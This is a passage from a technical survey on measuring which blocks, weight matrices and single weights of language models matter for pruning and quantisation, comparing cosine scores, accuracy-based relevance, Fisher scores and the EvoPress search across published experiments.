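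Removing or rounding one component at a time measures the damage from changing each one. Researchers can use these measurements to check scores that take less compute. The check matters most for whole blocks, because the second-order formula assumes small changes and deleting a block is a large one. Each measurement gives the damage when all other components are intact.

### What to measure

The cheapest scores involve no removal at all. Block Influence needs only one run of the original model, and it compares the vector that enters a block with the vector that leaves it:

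$$\mathrm{BI}(l)=1-\frac{x_l\cdot x_{l+1}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+1}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and the score is an average over all tokens of the calibration text. A block that leaves its input unchanged scores 0, and deleting it would have no effect. A block that only doubles the length of its input also scores 0, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

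Angular distance converts the same cosine into an angle. It can also span several blocks, comparing the input of block $l$ with the input of block $l+n$:

$$d(x_l,x_{l+n})=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x_l\cdot x_{l+n}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+n}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 0.95 gives a Block Influence of 0.05 and an angular distance of 0.10. When each change is measured on a single pair of vectors, the two scores always agree on which change is larger. In practice, the scores also differ because angular distance uses only the last token of each sequence, the only one whose vector depends on the whole sequence.

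The other measures need a run with the component removed or rounded. Perplexity after removal is the perplexity of the damaged model on a sample text. The error at the final output is the squared distance between the final vectors of the original model and those of the damaged one, so it needs no correct answers. Accuracy-based relevance uses test questions. If $A$ is the original model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without component $l$ and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, then

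$$\text{relevance}(l)=1-\frac{\max(A_{-l}-r,\,0)}{\max(A-r,\,0)}$$

On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. If the original model scores 75%, a component whose removal lowers accuracy to 65% has a relevance of 0.2, because the model loses a fifth of its margin over guessing. If accuracy falls to 25% or below, the relevance is 1. If accuracy rises to 80%, the relevance is −0.1. The formula is meaningless if the original model does no better than guessing.

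### Deleting blocks that barely turn the vector

Much of the interest in deleting whole blocks goes back to two papers from 2024. One of them, *ShortGPT* by Men, Xu and colleagues, introduced the name Block Influence and a simple method that scores every block on a calibration text and deletes those with the lowest scores.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, instead searched for a run of neighbouring blocks to delete. For a chosen number of blocks, such as eight, they computed the angular distance across every run of that length and picked the run with the smallest.

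The search is based on the idea that if each block adds only a little to the residual stream, deleting a run of blocks leaves the next block's input nearly unchanged. This also suggests that late blocks are safer to delete than early ones, because fewer blocks come after them to process the altered input. In the seven models that Gromov and colleagues tested, with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, the smallest distances were mostly among the later blocks, but the final block had distances at or near the maximum.

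After the deletion, the researchers retrained the models lightly, a step they call healing. They stored the remaining weights in 4 bits each and trained small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The retraining fits on a single graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

The main test was MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options each. As more blocks were removed, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came with 45% to 55% of the blocks removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The well-known claim that half of a model's blocks can be removed with little loss therefore fits Llama-2-70B but not most of the other models tested. On this test, retraining raised these fractions only slightly.

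Without retraining, the loss on web text jumped at about the same pruning fraction at which MMLU scores dropped. With retraining, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even past the point where MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance, so a retrained copy can predict ordinary text quite well and still fail MMLU. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell with any amount of pruning, which Gromov and colleagues take as a sign that the later blocks matter for reasoning.

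These experiments show that many blocks are dispensable for some purposes, but they are weak evidence that the score used to choose the blocks is a good guide to which ones matter least. Gromov and colleagues also deleted blocks without using a score, starting with the second-to-last and working backwards. After retraining, the resulting models did nearly as well as models pruned using the score.

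### A small change that later blocks amplify

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that a block can barely change its input and still be indispensable. For any labelled set of distinct inputs and any positive number, however small, they show that there is a transformer that classifies every input correctly and has one block whose Block Influence equals that number, while every other block scores higher. Deleting this lowest-scoring block reduces accuracy from 100% to zero.

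A model with three blocks and vectors of three numbers is enough to show the core of the proof. The model outputs "class 0" if the first number is larger than the second, and "class 1" otherwise. This comparison does not use the third number. The correct output is class 0.

| Stage | Original model | Without block 2 | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Block 1 adds 10 to the third number | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
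| Block 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 10) | deleted | 0.005 |
| Block 3 adds ten times the first number to itself and clears the third | (11, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.89 |
| Answer | class 0 | class 1 | |

Block 2 has a tiny score because adding 1 hardly changes the direction of a vector that already contains a 10. But block 3 multiplies the value in the first position, which is zero without block 2. Blocks 1 and 3 score high mostly because block 1 writes, and block 3 erases, a number that doesn't affect the answer. If 100 replaces 10 throughout, block 2's score falls to 0.00005, but the model depends on it just as much.

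The theorem establishes only that such models exist. To find out how often real models resemble them, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted one block at a time from three open models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured accuracy on ten datasets, including web text, program code, mathematics and common-sense questions. They did not test the first two and last two blocks, which are obviously important and would have been outliers. That left 28 blocks per model and 840 combinations of block and dataset across the three models.

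The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, so deleting blocks with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 21% of the variation in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo. Including the four outer blocks would probably have raised these percentages, but people who prune models already know to keep those blocks and have to choose among the rest.

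Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 blocks by cosine score and by actual damage. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, barely better than the 96.4% expected from a random ranking. Exact agreement is a harsh test, because there are 28 ranks and many blocks do almost the same damage. But even counting only the larger errors, the score misplaced 53.6% of the blocks.

Block 16 of OLMo is the clearest case. Its score is low enough to mark it for deletion, yet deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over the ten datasets and reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge to chance level. Hinostroza and colleagues interpret this as the amplification from their proof occurring in a real model.

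### Accuracy as the score

If cosine similarity is a poor guide to accuracy, researchers can measure accuracy directly. A block's importance then depends much more on the task. Deleting block 14 of OLMo lowered its accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a dataset of programming instructions. Deleting block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on the programming one. An earlier study by He and colleagues, *What Matters in Transformers?*, mapped cosine scores over several datasets and concluded that a block's importance is largely the same for all tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues reproduced the uniform maps with cosine scores, but the maps were no longer uniform when they switched to accuracy. None of their datasets tests refusals.

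They then used each score to remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, recomputing the score after every deletion and not retraining the model. The accuracies below are averages over eight benchmarks. In one setting, each benchmark got its own pruned model, calibrated on that benchmark's training questions. In the other, a single model was pruned using a mixture of calibration data and used for all eight benchmarks. The times are averages over four other calibration sets.

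| Score | Time | Accuracy, one model per task | Accuracy, one model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy-based relevance | 4.6 hours | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 9 minutes | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Divergence of the output | 4.8 hours | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Perplexity after removal | 4.6 hours | 54.9% | 47.1% |
| Taylor estimate from gradients | 10.4 hours | 52.4% | 56.1% |

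Accuracy is clearly the best selection criterion, but it has an advantage because it is also the final test, and the calibration questions come from the same benchmarks. More surprisingly, selecting by perplexity after removal worked worse than selecting by the cosine score, even though perplexity measures actual damage and the cosine score is computed without removing anything. Measuring the wrong kind of damage can evidently be worse than using a rough proxy. The Taylor estimate, which is related to the scores from second-order theory, also did badly, as expected for changes this large.

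Accuracy-based relevance takes more computation than cosine scores and depends on the calibration data. For a model with $N$ blocks and $T$ calibration examples, cosine scores for all blocks take $T$ runs and accuracy scores take $N\times T$, repeated after each deletion. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of LLaMA-3-70B would take 1.1 to 8.5 days on two H100 processors, depending on the calibration set. Because the procedure deletes whichever block looks least relevant at each step, it may also miss a better combination of blocks to delete.

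The dependence on data is the more serious problem. The pruned model still averaged 63.2% over the eight benchmarks when the calibration set contained only questions from the ARC-Easy science test, but it averaged 50.2% when the set contained only web text. The cosine method stayed near 60% with every calibration set, so it may be the better choice for a developer whose data doesn't cover everything the model will have to do.

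Accuracy scores also weaken the claim about reasoning. On LLaMA-3-8B, pruning by cosine similarity quickly lowered results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sentence that continues a text. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose blocks by accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions, the model kept more than 75% accuracy after losing 22% of its blocks, so part of the earlier damage came from deleting the wrong blocks. The comparison is slightly uneven because they deleted blocks one at a time from anywhere in the model, while Gromov's search deletes a single run of consecutive blocks. They report that some of the differences shrink when both scores follow the same procedure.

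Retraining hides much of the difference between the scores used to choose blocks. After a quarter of the blocks were removed and the model was trained on the task, choosing by accuracy gave 60.5% and choosing by cosine similarity gave 59.6%, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect result. Even random deletion was competitive. The method mattered more when half of the blocks were removed, with 42.2% for accuracy, 31.2% for cosine similarity and 20.5% for random deletion. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best stage of training, which inflates the results for all three methods. Even so, a good result after light pruning and retraining is weak evidence that the score identified the right blocks.

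### Windows of eight blocks

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the case for cosine distance. The method deletes a run of blocks and replaces them with a single matrix, fitted on calibration text so that the stream after the cut resembles what the deleted blocks would have produced. The matrix merges into the last feed-forward matrix before the cut, so it adds no weights.

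To check their selection rule, they tried every window of eight neighbouring blocks in Llama 3 8B, which has 32. For each window, they computed the cosine and Euclidean distances across it, deleted it, fitted the matrix and ran a set of benchmarks. Accuracy was highest for the window with the smallest cosine distance, and generally rose as cosine distance fell. Euclidean distance was misleading, with low values at windows whose removal did great harm. This is probably because vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so an early block can greatly change the stream's direction by adding a vector that is small in absolute terms.

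This result doesn't necessarily contradict the correlation of −0.15 in OLMo, because the two experiments used the score for different tasks. Shopkhoev and colleagues needed to find one good window among about two dozen, some of which were plainly bad choices because they included the first blocks. Hinostroza's test excluded the obvious cases and used the score to rank single blocks in the middle. Neighbouring windows also share seven of their eight blocks, so accuracy changes gradually from one position to the next, and the two dozen results amount to far fewer independent tests. A block like OLMo's sixteenth would make every window containing it a bad choice, so a search over windows might avoid it even if the score couldn't identify that block on its own.

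The fitted matrix may also compensate for some bad choices of which blocks to remove. In the three-block example, block 1 writes a 10 into the third position. A matrix that adds a tenth of this number to the first position replaces block 2 completely, and the model answers correctly again. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Shopkhoev and colleagues found the same relation between cosine distance and accuracy with Gromov's method, which doesn't use a fitted matrix.

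The results are compatible because cosine distance is useful for finding a stretch of blocks that a model can spare, but unreliable for judging any particular block. The pruning table also supports using it to find such a stretch, since the cosine score was the best alternative to accuracy when one model was used for all tasks. The exhaustive search is not strong evidence beyond Llama 3 8B, the only model for which Shopkhoev and colleagues report it in detail.

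Whether a component counts as spare also depends on the measure. At 25% compression of Llama 3 8B, Gromov's method lowered average benchmark accuracy from 70% to 58% and raised perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 3.1 to 2,217. Adding the fitted matrix raised accuracy modestly, to 62%, but cut perplexity to 21, which restored the model's ability to predict text.

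### Rounding one matrix at a time

Quantisation experiments usually round one weight matrix at a time, because each matrix can have its own number of bits. In *MXSens*, Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) rounded each matrix in turn to 4 bits, left the others at full precision and recorded the error at the final output on 128 samples of web text. They divided each error by the largest in the model to give each matrix a score between 0 and 1.

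In LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, rounding an early matrix caused a larger final error than rounding a late one, because the error grew as it passed through the later blocks. Qwen1.5-7B was most sensitive to rounding in the middle. The growth in error is the same amplification as in the three-block example, where a block was deleted. GPTQ minimises the output error measured at each matrix, which doesn't include this later amplification.

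The error at the final output also has a weakness, because it gives every entry the same weight, whether or not that entry could change the next token. Harma and colleagues don't compare their scores with the perplexity rise from rounding each matrix, so the evidence for the scores is indirect. They use the scores to decide how many columns of each matrix get 6 bits instead of 4. With 4-bit weights and activations on average, their quantised LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 7.63, against 8.11 and 8.38 for two rival methods and 6.13 for the original model. On Qwen1.5-7B, their method did worse than both rivals. The methods also differ in number format and in how they treat outliers, so neither result isolates the effect of the scores.

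Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FAMPWQ*, did make the direct comparison. Their score is a variation on Fisher information. It computes the average squared slopes $F$ twice, once with the original weights $\theta_l$ of a matrix and once after adding the actual rounding error $\delta_l$, and takes the relative change:

$$s_l=\frac{\lVert F(\theta_l+\delta_l)-F(\theta_l)\rVert}{\lVert F(\theta_l)\rVert}$$

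A matrix gets a high score if rounding it changes the shape of the loss around it. The second-order formula doesn't imply that this score tracks the damage, so it has to be checked against measurements. Lee and colleagues rounded each layer separately and measured the rise in perplexity, which had a correlation with their score of 0.91 for LLaMA-7B and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The score also proved useful for distributing bits. At an average of 3.5 bits, allocation by Fisher score raised perplexity by 0.42, compared with 0.85 for allocation by the size of the weights and 1.19 for random allocation. When Lee and colleagues replaced the real rounding error with generic noise, the quantised models had a perplexity up to 0.56 higher.

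The experiments differ in too many ways for the gap between 0.91 and OLMo's −0.15 to show that Fisher scores work and cosine scores fail. Rounding a matrix to a few bits is a much smaller change than deleting a block, and one study measured perplexity while the other measured accuracy. The treatment of extreme cases may matter most. Lee and colleagues report that sensitivities within one model span orders of magnitude, and that the attention value matrices and final feed-forward matrices are far more sensitive than the rest. A few extreme points can produce a high correlation on their own. If one matrix does a hundred times the damage of any other and has by far the highest score, the correlation will be close to 1 even when the score orders all the others at random. Hinostroza's sample excluded the outermost blocks, which were the outliers.

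A developer deciding how many bits to give each matrix may mainly need to identify the few extreme ones. But the correlation doesn't establish that the score can rank the ordinary ones. At this scale, the developer could instead measure each matrix's effect directly, since a model with 224 matrices needs 225 runs over the test text. The Fisher computation took between 24 and 64 minutes on models of up to 14 billion weights.

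### Single weights with extreme effects

Tests of whole matrices can miss how much of the damage comes from very few weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on question-answering tasks fell to the level of guessing. When they removed about 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger, accuracy fell by a few percentage points at most.

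They call such a parameter a super weight. A model has at most a handful, and those they found are in the final feed-forward matrix of an early block, one of the two kinds of matrix that Lee found to be sensitive. The super weight produces one enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through the rest of the model. Super weights are easy to find among billions of parameters because running the model once on any prompt is enough to reveal this activation.

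*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, also from 2024, studied the spikes directly. In the models it examined, a few activations were up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones, and their values hardly depended on the input. Setting them to zero ruined the model's performance, but setting them to their average value made almost no difference. They therefore act as constants that the later blocks rely on, and a method that preserves the constant can discard the variation around it.

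Super weights complicate rounding as well as pruning. Like other outliers, they make the grid of their group coarser, but clipping them would destroy the model. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the super weight at full precision and clip the other outliers. With only the super weight exempt from rounding, simple round-to-nearest worked with much larger groups than before.

Columns show a milder form of the same concentration. Harma and colleagues scored each column of a matrix by the sum of its squared inputs, the diagonal of the Hessian that GPTQ uses. In Llama-2-7B they stored the 32 highest-scoring columns of every matrix at 6 bits and the rest at 4, which left perplexity about 0.5 above the original. Raising those 32 columns to 8 bits cut the gap to about 0.3. The columns make up less than 1% of each matrix, and the change added about 0.005 bits per weight.

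## Experiments on whole models: whether component scores add up

A real build changes many components at once. Deleting a quarter of a 32-block model removes eight blocks, and a 3-bit build rounds all 224 weight matrices. Most methods score every component at every level of compression, then choose the combination with the lowest sum of scores that fits the size limit. The earlier calculation with 5 and 3 bits worked this way, and so does the linearity theorem's forecast of perplexity.

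Strictly, adding scores assumes additivity, meaning that the damage from compressing several components together equals the sum of the damages measured one at a time. But a method that only chooses between combinations needs only a weaker condition, monotonicity, meaning that a combination with a lower total score does less damage. If monotonicity fails too, a solver can find the lowest possible total and still return a bad model.

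Both conditions can fail in either direction. Suppose block A adds 10 to one entry of the residual stream and block B subtracts 10 from the same entry. Suppose also that blocks C and D each write the same value, and a later block needs only one copy.

| Pair | Error without the first | Error without the second | Sum | Error without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (cancel out) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
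| C and D (duplicates) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Duplicates are the greater danger in pruning, because each of them looks free to delete.

### Removing more and losing less

Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2025), in *EvoPress*, found a case of the first kind in Llama-3-8B. They deleted attention parts and feed-forward parts separately. One set of deletions raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles, from 5.54 to 188.01. Making further deletions on top of these lowered it to 24.39. Perplexity also fell on two collections of web text, from 147 to 36 and from 70 to 26, so the effect is not limited to WikiText-2.

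If no deletion has a negative score, the second set must have the higher total, yet it did less damage. A likely reason is that some of the parts that the first set left in place added vectors that were useful only in combination with the deleted parts. The example proves that monotonicity can fail, but it is a single case and both models are badly damaged, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

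Sieberling and colleagues removed random sets of two, four and six blocks from Llama-3-8B and compared the resulting perplexity with the average perplexity from removing each of those blocks alone. The average was a strong predictor for the smallest sets but became less reliable as the sets grew. For sets of eight, ten and twelve blocks they switched to cosine similarity and squared error as scores, and the correlations degraded further. They conclude that monotonicity holds at light compression and decays rapidly at medium levels. Some of the decline after the switch may come from weaker scores, but this can't explain the decline from two to six blocks, where the score stayed the same.

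### Searching over whole models

If the damage from compressing several components together can't be computed from their individual scores, the alternative is to build the compressed model and measure it. EvoPress does this with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a candidate model and keeps the best result.

1. SparseGPT prunes every weight matrix separately to many levels of sparsity, one million weights apart. The results go into a database, so that the search can assemble any candidate model from stored parts.
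2. The first candidate has the target sparsity, say 70%, in every matrix.
3. The search makes 64 altered copies of the candidate. Each alteration prunes one random matrix a step further and another a step less, so the total size stays fixed. A copy gets between one and three such swaps, most often one.
4. All 64 copies run on 2,048 tokens of text, and the eight with the lowest KL divergence from the original model survive. These eight run on 16,384 tokens, which leaves two. The last two and the unaltered candidate run on 65,536 tokens.
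5. The best of these three becomes the new candidate, and the search returns to step 3. Sieberling and colleagues ran 400 rounds.

The staged selection makes the search practical. One round processes about 460,000 tokens, whereas testing every copy on the full sample would take more than nine times as many. For quantisation, the database holds GPTQ versions of each matrix at 2 to 6 bits, and the search allows swaps only between matrices of the same size.

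Sieberling and colleagues checked whether EvoPress finds the best configuration by comparing it with an exhaustive search. The task was to remove twelve blocks from Llama-3-8B by choosing six of 16 pairs of neighbouring blocks. They tested all 8,008 combinations, and EvoPress reached the best one in its sixth generation, after evaluating 56 models.

Nobody can run the same check on the full problem, which has hundreds of matrices and ten or more levels for each. However, sixteen runs from different random starts reached similar allocations for Llama-3-8B at 70% sparsity. The paper also proves that the search converges quickly, but only for linear functions and exact measurements. Linear functions are the additive case, which the paper's own example refutes. The paper argues that the proof is still relevant because additive methods partly work, so the real problem should be close enough to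 linear for small steps to lead in the right direction.

### What the search gains over adding scores

The most informative comparison is on Mistral-7B, where the search, like the methods it was compared with, could delete only whole blocks. One of those methods adds up Block Influence, the cosine score. Another, Shortened Llama, removes each block separately, measures the perplexity, and then deletes the blocks whose removal raised it least. The unpruned model's perplexity on WikiText-2 is 4.82.

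| Blocks removed (of 32) | Block Influence | Measured one at a time | EvoPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.19 | 6.64 | 6.33 |
| 8 | 43.3 | 14.9 | 9.46 |
| 12 | 2,899 | 440 | 21.6 |
| 16 | 2,423 | 5,242 | 109 |

The scores in the middle column are based on real damage, so they are as good as single-block scores can be for this measure. Adding them up works almost as well as searching when four blocks are removed. When twelve are removed, it gives a perplexity twenty times higher than searching does, and the difference must come mostly from interactions between the deletions. A perplexity of 109 is very poor for a model that started below 5, although Sieberling and colleagues call their half-size models functional.

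For unstructured pruning, the strongest competing method was OWL, by Yin and colleagues, which sets each block's sparsity according to the outliers in its activations. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for Llama-3-8B, with average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense tests in brackets. The original model has a perplexity of 5.54 and an average accuracy of 68.6%.

| Sparsity | Equal for all | OWL | EvoPress |
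|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.05 (64.3%) | 8.13 (64.3%) | 7.63 (65.0%) |
| 60% | 13.9 (58.2%) | 12.4 (59.3%) | 11.0 (60.5%) |
| 70% | 85.8 (44.1%) | 48.1 (48.4%) | 28.8 (50.8%) |

At 50% the choice of method hardly affects accuracy. At 70% it matters a lot, but even the best copy has lost 18 points.

OWL's developers found that it did worse than equal bits when applied to quantisation. Also for quantisation, Sieberling and colleagues compared EvoPress with dynamic programming, which finds exactly the lowest possible sum of the matrices' relative output errors. At an average of 3 bits, dynamic programming gave Llama-3-8B a perplexity of 29.0, against 12.2 with equal bits and 7.5 with EvoPress. It also gave higher perplexity than equal bits on Mistral-7B and on Phi-3-Medium, a model with 14 billion weights. On Llama-3-8B, though, its average accuracy was one point higher than with equal bits.

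This failure may occur because the errors don't add up, or because errors measured at a matrix's own output poorly predict the damage later in the model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also omits the second stage of the full rival method, a random search, because that stage takes a lot of compute on large models.

The allocations that EvoPress found also suggest that the importance of a block is not fixed. EvoPress left the first block among the densest when pruning weights, but compressed it more than any other block when quantising Llama-3.1-8B. In both cases it gave extra capacity to the attention value matrices, which is consistent with the high sensitivity that Lee and colleagues measured for them.

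### Updating the scores along the way

Recomputing the scores after each change is a compromise between adding fixed scores and a full search. In block pruning, a one-shot method scores all blocks in the original model and deletes the eight with the lowest scores together. An iterative method deletes one block, rescores the other 31 in the damaged model, deletes the next, and so on. If two blocks are duplicates, deleting one gives the other a high score, so the iterative method keeps it.

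On Llama-2-7B, Sieberling and colleagues compared EvoPress with two methods that score blocks by perplexity: Shortened Llama, which scores them once, and SLEB, which rescores them after each deletion. With eight blocks removed, Shortened Llama reached a perplexity of 13.9 in 8 minutes, SLEB 9.5 in two hours, and EvoPress 10.3 in 44 minutes. With sixteen removed, perplexity was 146 for Shortened Llama, 117 for SLEB and 47 for EvoPress. Rescoring captures most of the benefit at moderate pruning. EvoPress, unlike SLEB, can restore a deleted block, which probably explains its lead when half of the blocks are removed.

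Iterative pruning takes its later measurements on a model that earlier deletions have already damaged. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prune & Comp*, trace part of the distortion to the length of the vectors in the residual stream. Every block in the two Llama models they examined lengthens these vectors, one early block by more than 70%. When a block is deleted, the next one therefore receives shorter vectors. It normalises its input, so it still adds a vector of the usual length, which is now larger relative to the vector it is added to.

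This distorts the cosine score directly. If a block adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to a stream of length 10, its Block Influence is 0.019. If earlier deletions have shortened the stream to 7, the same addition scores 0.038, and the block looks twice as important although its output hasn't changed.

The remedy is to measure how much a block lengthens the vectors, then delete the block and multiply the earlier weights by that factor. This adds no computation when the model runs. Chen and colleagues combined this rescaling with iterative scoring when removing five blocks from Llama-3-8B. Average perplexity over three texts fell from 28.7 to 14.6 when blocks were chosen by Block Influence, and from 15.5 to 13.0 when they were chosen by scores based on perplexity. These results don't isolate the effect of iteration. The smaller gain for perplexity-based scores suggests that choosing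 blocks with a better score leaves less damage to repair.

Quantisation raises the same issue, since rounding most of a model changes how much the remaining precision matters. Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ScaleBITS* by quantising a whole model and then restoring one layer at a time to higher precision. They compared the actual improvement with two estimates based on gradients. Gradients taken at the quantised model ranked the layers correctly but overstated the improvement, while gradients taken at the original model gave no meaningful ranking.

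The result fits the second-order theory. A heavily quantised model is far from any minimum of the loss, so its slopes are large, and multiplying a weight's slope by the proposed change in that weight is enough to estimate the effect on the loss.

ScaleBITS uses these estimates to assign bits to small tiles of 64 by 128 weights. It first reorders the rows and columns of each matrix to group sensitive weights together. It then adds bits to the tiles where they help most until it reaches the bit budget, and then moves bits from the least to the most sensitive tiles. It recomputes the scores in every round and undoes any round that increases the loss. For Llama-3-8B, this took 16 to 36 rounds and no more than an hour on one H100 processor.

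At 2.1 bits per weight, the ScaleBITS copy had a perplexity of 11.8, compared with 340 for GPTQ with equal bits and 5.5 for the original model. It scored 39% on MMLU, while GPTQ did no better than guessing and the original scored 65%. At 3.1 bits the gap was much smaller, with a perplexity of 6.6 for ScaleBITS and 6.9 for GPTQ. ScaleBITS simply rounded weights to the nearest value in these tests, so below 3 bits its allocation of bits preserved performance better than GPTQ's careful rounding.

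### Two models with opposite profiles

If interactions are weak enough to ignore, the remaining question is how good the scores need to be. HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, using GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 12 blocks, and Mistral-7B. They first quantised only the query, key and value matrices and scored each block by the Hessian trace of the error in its own attention output. The most sensitive block scored 41 times as high as the least sensitive in GPT-2 and 135 times as high in Mistral.

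The blocks ranked differently in the two models, with the score peaking at block 3 and then declining in GPT-2 but rising towards the end in Mistral. A rule that protects early blocks would help GPT-2 but leave Mistral's highest-scoring blocks underprotected. Harma and colleagues found the opposite order in Mistral-7B, but they measured the error at the final output, whereas the trace stops at the block's own attention. So even within one model, how the score changes with depth depends on what it measures.

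The researchers also measured sensitivity directly in GPT-2 by rounding one block at a time to each number of bits and recording the KL divergence at the output. This required loading the model about 73 times. At budgets of 3.5 bits and above, the resulting builds were almost no better than those based on the trace, with an average perplexity difference of 0.17. At exactly 3 bits, the differences were large.

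| GPT-2 attention at an average of 3 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| (Original model) | 24.4 |
| Equal bits | 38.3 |
| Trace, weighted by the number of later blocks | 43.9 |
| Measured one block at a time | 45.4 |
| Trace | 86.4 |

Every attempt to improve on equal bits made the model worse. With an average of exactly 3 bits, any unequal allocation must put at least one block at 2 bits, which harms GPT-2 badly. The third result is the most informative about additivity because its allocation had the lowest total measured block damage, including damage at 2 bits, yet still performed worse than equal bits. Rounding the other blocks to 3 bits probably makes the 2-bit blocks more harmful than they were alone.

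On Mistral, by contrast, allocation by the trace at 3 bits lowered perplexity from 8.74 to 5.23, close to the original model's 4.82, even though the same arithmetic forces some of its blocks to 2 bits. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues do not explain this difference. They also tested two scores with each of two solvers on Mistral. At 3 bits, the trace gave a perplexity of 5.27, against 5.30 for a Fisher-like score, and at 6 bits all four combinations were practically equal. Given the same scores, the solver made no noticeable difference. The Mistral figures come from one run each on about 33,000 tokens, so a gap of 0.03 is weak evidence that the trace is the better score. The small role of the solver is plausible, because the lowest total is easy to find.

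When they quantised all seven matrices in every Mistral block, they compared the trace with a rule that uses no scores. The rule gives the gate matrix and the widening feed-forward matrix one extra bit and the final feed-forward matrix one bit less. With a minimum of 3 bits everywhere and an average of 4.5, the rule reached a perplexity of 6.93 and the trace 7.16. But equal allocation at 4 bits reached 6.94 with a smaller file, so both methods had little benefit at this size. At an average of 3.5 bits, the trace did better, with 7.51 against 7.88. The minimum mattered more than the choice of method. Without it, the rule put 30 of the 32 final feed-forward matrices at 2 bits, and perplexity was 32.3.

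### Scores without calibration text

Except for the fixed rule, all these scores depend on sample text. Zhang and colleagues object that a score may overfit its sample and that running a large model forwards and backwards takes a lot of computation. Their method, NSDS, estimates sensitivity from the weights alone. Half of the score is kurtosis, a standard measure of how many extreme values a distribution contains. It is included because outliers make the rounding grid coarse. For the other half, NSDS splits each matrix into independent directions and gives a higher score when many of them are strong. A direction counts for more if it responds to a very specific pattern or, in matrices that write to the residual stream, if it strongly affects the scores of vocabulary tokens.

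NSDS converts the two halves of the score to values $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. Its basic form combines them as $1-(1-a)(1-b)$. Values of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.95, so one high value is enough to protect a block. In the 3-bit comparison described earlier, where the higher-scoring half of Llama-3.1-8B's blocks got 4 bits and the rest got 2, the NSDS copy scored 69.7% on HellaSwag. The copies made with the four rival methods scored between 64.2% and 68.2%, and the original model scored 82.0%.

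NSDS removes the dependence on text but still assumes that blocks are independent, because it ranks each one without considering which others get 2 bits. Dependence on text may also be a minor problem for ranking blocks. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues computed their traces for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and again on web text, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9995. The choice of sample affects GPTQ's rounding of individual weights far more than it affects which blocks look sensitive. However, both samples were ordinary prose, and neither tested how the model responds to unusual requests.

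### When a search is worth the cost

For models quantised to 4 bits or more, it is usually enough to use scores that take little compute or to give every component the same number of bits. At 4 bits, EvoPress improved Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 6.48 to 5.86 on WikiText-2, but only from 9.50 to 9.44 on web text. Simple methods are also usually enough for pruning up to half of the individual weights or about an eighth of the blocks. A developer who wants to remove a quarter of the blocks should at least rescore the remaining ones after each deletion. Below 3 bits, or with more than a quarter of the blocks removed, searching for a better configuration or updating the scores brings large measured gains, but these models are also the most damaged.

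Computing time is little reason not to search, because EvoPress takes a few hours on one consumer graphics card and a developer runs the search only once for a file that thousands of people may download. Hardware support is a more practical limit. When Sieberling and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, it accepted only 4-bit and 8-bit matrices and required the query, key and value matrices of a block to have the same bit width.

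A search also optimises only what it measures. The clearest example is a repair step in the Mistral experiments of HosseinpourFardi and colleagues. After quantisation, they adjusted the first block's weights to bring its attention output closer to the original's. This reduced the error they were minimising by a factor of 4.6, and the change passed a check on held-out text, but the whole model's perplexity rose from 7.4 to 239.5.

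EvoPress avoids this problem by measuring KL divergence at the final output, but it does so on educational web pages. If a refusal begins at one in 100,000 positions in such text, as in the earlier example, even the largest sample in a round of pruning contains fewer than one such position on average. EvoPress would then select a swap that weakens refusals but slightly improves the prediction of ordinary prose.

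## Comparing outputs: accuracy, perplexity, flips and divergence

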